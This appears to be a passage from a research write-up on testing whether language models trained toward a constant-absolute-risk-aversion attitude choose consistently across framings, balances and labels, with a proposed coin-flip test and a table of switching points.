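The menus give a starting balance, such as $70,000 in one question and $25,000 in another, but the gambles change too. In the $70,000 question, both options risk losing $70,000, and the CARA agent picks the one where that loss is less likely. A test of whether starting wealth matters would keep the gamble fixed and change only the balance. The questions also include gains and losses, but they do not describe the same outcome both as a gain and as a loss.

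Each question stands alone, so the model has no earlier wins or losses to react to. Replacing dollars with processor time changes the resource itself as well as its label.

These studies come closest to testing whether a model's choices depend on how the options are described when they give the odds in words. In that format, the four character-trained models matched the CARA agent in 95% to 100% of cases. This is encouraging, because a model that always gives the target answer must also be consistent. But the questions were not reworded copies of the menus, and stating the odds differently may not change a model's reference point.

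The constitution also does not specify the level from which to count each "change" in the model's resources when applying the formula. The system prompt in the menu tests filled this gap by describing every amount as a change to the model's wealth. Real offers come without that explanation, so a model could apply the formula without an arithmetical error and still count each option from a different level, in which case CARA's constancy fails.

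### Testing a trained model for constancy

The coin flip for $100 would make a simple test. Half of the prompts would offer the model a choice between a sure payment and the flip. The other half would give it $100, then have it choose between returning part of it for sure and flipping a coin to decide whether it returns all or none. In both halves, the researchers would vary the sure amount that the model ends up with and find where it switches from the flip to the sure amount.

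| What the model has learned | Switches at, when offered winnings | Switches at, when returning money |
|---|---|---|
| CARA with an α of 0.01 | $37.99 | $37.99 |
| The value function, counting from the level in the wording | $45.49 | $54.51 |
| Comparing averages | $50 | $50 |
| Always taking the sure option | never gambles | never gambles |

The difference between a model's two switching points measures how constant its risk attitude is, and their distance from $37.99 measures how close it is to the intended degree of caution. A test needs both measures because a model that always takes the sure option is perfectly constant but too cautious, as Gemma-4-31B seemed to be. The researchers could then repeat the questions with different balances, after invented wins or losses, and with different labels on the money.

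The same questions could serve as training data. A trainer can reword each small gamble any number of times, because the CARA answer stays the same. She should hold back at least one kind of change, such as earlier losses, for testing. If a model trained only on different wordings and balances still switches near $37.99 after a run of losses, it has probably learned more than which phrases to ignore.
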